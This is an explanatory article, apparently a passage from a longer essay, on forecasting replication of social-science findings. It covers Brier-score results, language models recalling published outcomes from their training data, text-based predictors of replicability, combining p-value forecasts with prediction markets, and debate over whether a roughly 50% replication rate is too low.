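The third round used a different source, a project that replicated studies of health behaviour, and only about half the teams achieved a Brier score better than 0.25. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had learned to expect a replication rate of around 55%, when the actual rate was 46%. That can explain only a small part of the result, because forecasting nine points too high on every claim adds just 0.09² = 0.008 to the score. Overconfidence about the most promising claims worsened scores more. The models still separated strong claims from weak ones nearly as well as before, but far fewer of the claims with the highest forecasts replicated than the forecasts implied. With 41 claims, luck alone also moves a team's score by about 0.03.

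The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on them to evaluate research. The results suggest that automated methods can learn from some outcomes in a collection of studies to forecast others in it, but that their probabilities do not transfer reliably to another collection. Choosing comparison studies for a shrinkage prior raises a similar problem.

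#### Language models and leaked answers

A language model's training data may include the result of a replication, in which case the model can recall the result instead of predicting it. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which tests language models on prediction-market questions, describes a way to detect this. If a model is much more accurate about events reported before its training data ended than about later ones, it is probably recalling the earlier outcomes.

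Many tests on replications can't show how well forecasts match the actual results. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) had models answer as if they were participants in 14 experiments, then checked whether the simulated results agreed with the human replications. This method is attractive because it doesn't require recruiting participants. However, the 14 experiments come from the second Many Labs project, whose results had been public since 2018, so the models may have seen them in training. Even if they hadn't, 14 experiments are too few to measure accuracy well.

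Teams in the first two rounds of the Challenge submitted their forecasts before the SCORE outcomes appeared in April 2026, so those outcomes could not have been in their models' training data. The training data of newer language models may include them, so a fair test of those models will require replications that finish after their training. The Challenge ranked teams rather than types of method, so its scores don't measure how well language models in particular can forecast.

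Some reports of language models checking research concern reproducing published results, which is a different task from predicting replication. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had models reanalyse the original data from 180 studies to see whether they reached the published result. A model could do this perfectly and still be unable to predict what new data would show, because a chance result in the original sample will reappear each time someone repeats the analysis on that sample.

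### Information beyond the p-value

A replication's sample size is usually known in advance. Vu and Faridani estimate that the sample sizes chosen in the three older projects raised replication rates by about a third, compared with repeating each study at its original size.

Larger samples and larger effects in the original study also predict successful replication. Simple effects replicate more often than interactions, in which the effect depends on a second variable. For example, the blood pressure treatment might work better in women than in men. Interactions are harder to estimate because each is a difference between two differences.

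A paper's wording also gives some information about whether its findings will replicate. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* used 299 psychology and behavioural economics studies that other laboratories had repeated. Adding each paper's text to a model that already used many other facts about the study and its authors improved predictions for studies the model had not been trained on.

Text models are easy to overrate, though. Another group had trained a model on the text of 388 replicated studies to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* found duplicate papers in the training data, which can inflate a model's measured accuracy if one copy is used for training and the other for testing. The model's scores also varied with language style, which does not cause a finding to replicate. Researchers writing in AI Snake Oil had found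 errors in machine-learning studies in over a dozen fields and were sceptical of this one from the start (*ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*). Even a model without such errors could stop working once authors learned which phrases raised its scores.

Tyner and colleagues report that *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, a companion paper from the same programme, found only modest correlations between replication outcomes and several other indicators of credibility.

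Experts may know things that a p-value can't reveal, such as whether a result contradicts a dozen others. The markets' better score in social science, 0.190 against 0.217, is consistent with that, although it rests on few studies. A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the two methods. For any set of findings, the average of two forecasts scores

(mean of the two Brier scores) − (average squared difference between the forecasts) / 4.

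The average of the p-value forecast and the market price could not have scored worse than 0.218 on the 70 studies. If the two typically differed by 20 percentage points, their average would have scored about 0.208, better than either alone. The gain comes from disagreement between the forecasts, so it is greatest when they rely on different information.

### Is one half a low rate?

Replication teams usually plan for a very high chance of detecting the original effect. The median replication in the SCORE project had 99.6% power to do so, and the 2015 and 2016 projects aimed for 92%. A success rate of about half looks very poor by comparison.

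A replication's planned power assumes that the original estimate is exactly right. In Vu's simulation with a true effect of 2.5 standard errors, replications planned for 90% power to detect each significant original estimate succeeded only 77% of the time, even when journals published every result.

The formulas from earlier sections give a rough idea of what to expect in the SCORE project. Suppose an original finding has p = 0.005 and its replication has 99.6% power to detect the original estimate. The replication then needs 2.7 times the original sample, which is close to the ratio of the project's median sample sizes (545 for replications and 206 for original studies). The other inputs come from the blood pressure example, with everything measured in standard errors of the original study.

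| Assumption | Chance of a significant repeat |
|---|---|
| The original estimate is exactly right | 99.6% |
| Flat prior | 92% |
| Shrinkage prior with variance 2 | 75% |
| The same prior, with heterogeneity of 0.8 | 60% |

The last figure falls to 52% if the heterogeneity is counted as part of the prior's variance instead of added to it. These assumptions can therefore explain an observed rate of 49% or 55%. The calculation can't prove that they are the right explanation, since nobody estimated the inputs from the SCORE studies, and other combinations would fit as well.

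Rubin (2026), in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, argues that nobody can call a replication rate too low without saying what it should be, and that the best rate depends on the purpose of the research. Researchers could get close to 100% by testing only what they already know, but they would discover almost nothing. Exploratory work should produce more false leads than work that doctors or governments are about to use. For followers of the philosopher Karl Popper, a failed replication can even be progress, because it refutes a theory.

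Rubin finds that the replication rate in six forecasting studies was about 13 points lower than researchers expected, at roughly 50% instead of 63%. Rubin doubts that a gap of this size amounts to a crisis and suggests lowering expectations as part of the remedy.

Tyner and colleagues agree that the optimal replication rate is unknown and write that the problem to solve "is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence". But they think high replicability may matter more once people use findings for policy or practice. One of them, Noah Haber, has said he is still unsure how much the rates should bother anyone.

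Rubin expects the objection that unexpectedly low replication rates are a sign of poor methods and false positives. Rubin replies that a replication can fail for other reasons, such as bad luck or a difference in setting that nobody thought important. That could explain any single failure, but it is less convincing across 164 papers whose replications had large samples, especially since the typical effect shrank by more than half.

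The 13-point gap probably also understates how overconfident ordinary readers are, because it comes from people who volunteered to forecast replications, many of whom must have known how the earlier projects turned out. A doctor or journalist who reads one significant result may well assume it is true. Lowering expectations would help such readers, but it wouldn't give a funder more findings to build on.

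Another benchmark, which doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, is the replication rate researchers would get if they met their own stated standard of 80% power. Suppose half of the hypotheses they test are true, and each replication has 99% power to detect a true effect. About 93% of significant findings would then replicate. If only one hypothesis in ten were true, the rate would still be 64%. A rate near one half is therefore hard to explain by unlikely hypotheses alone. It suggests that many original studies were too small to detect their effects reliably, that researchers tried several analyses and reported the best, or that the effects change from one study to the next.
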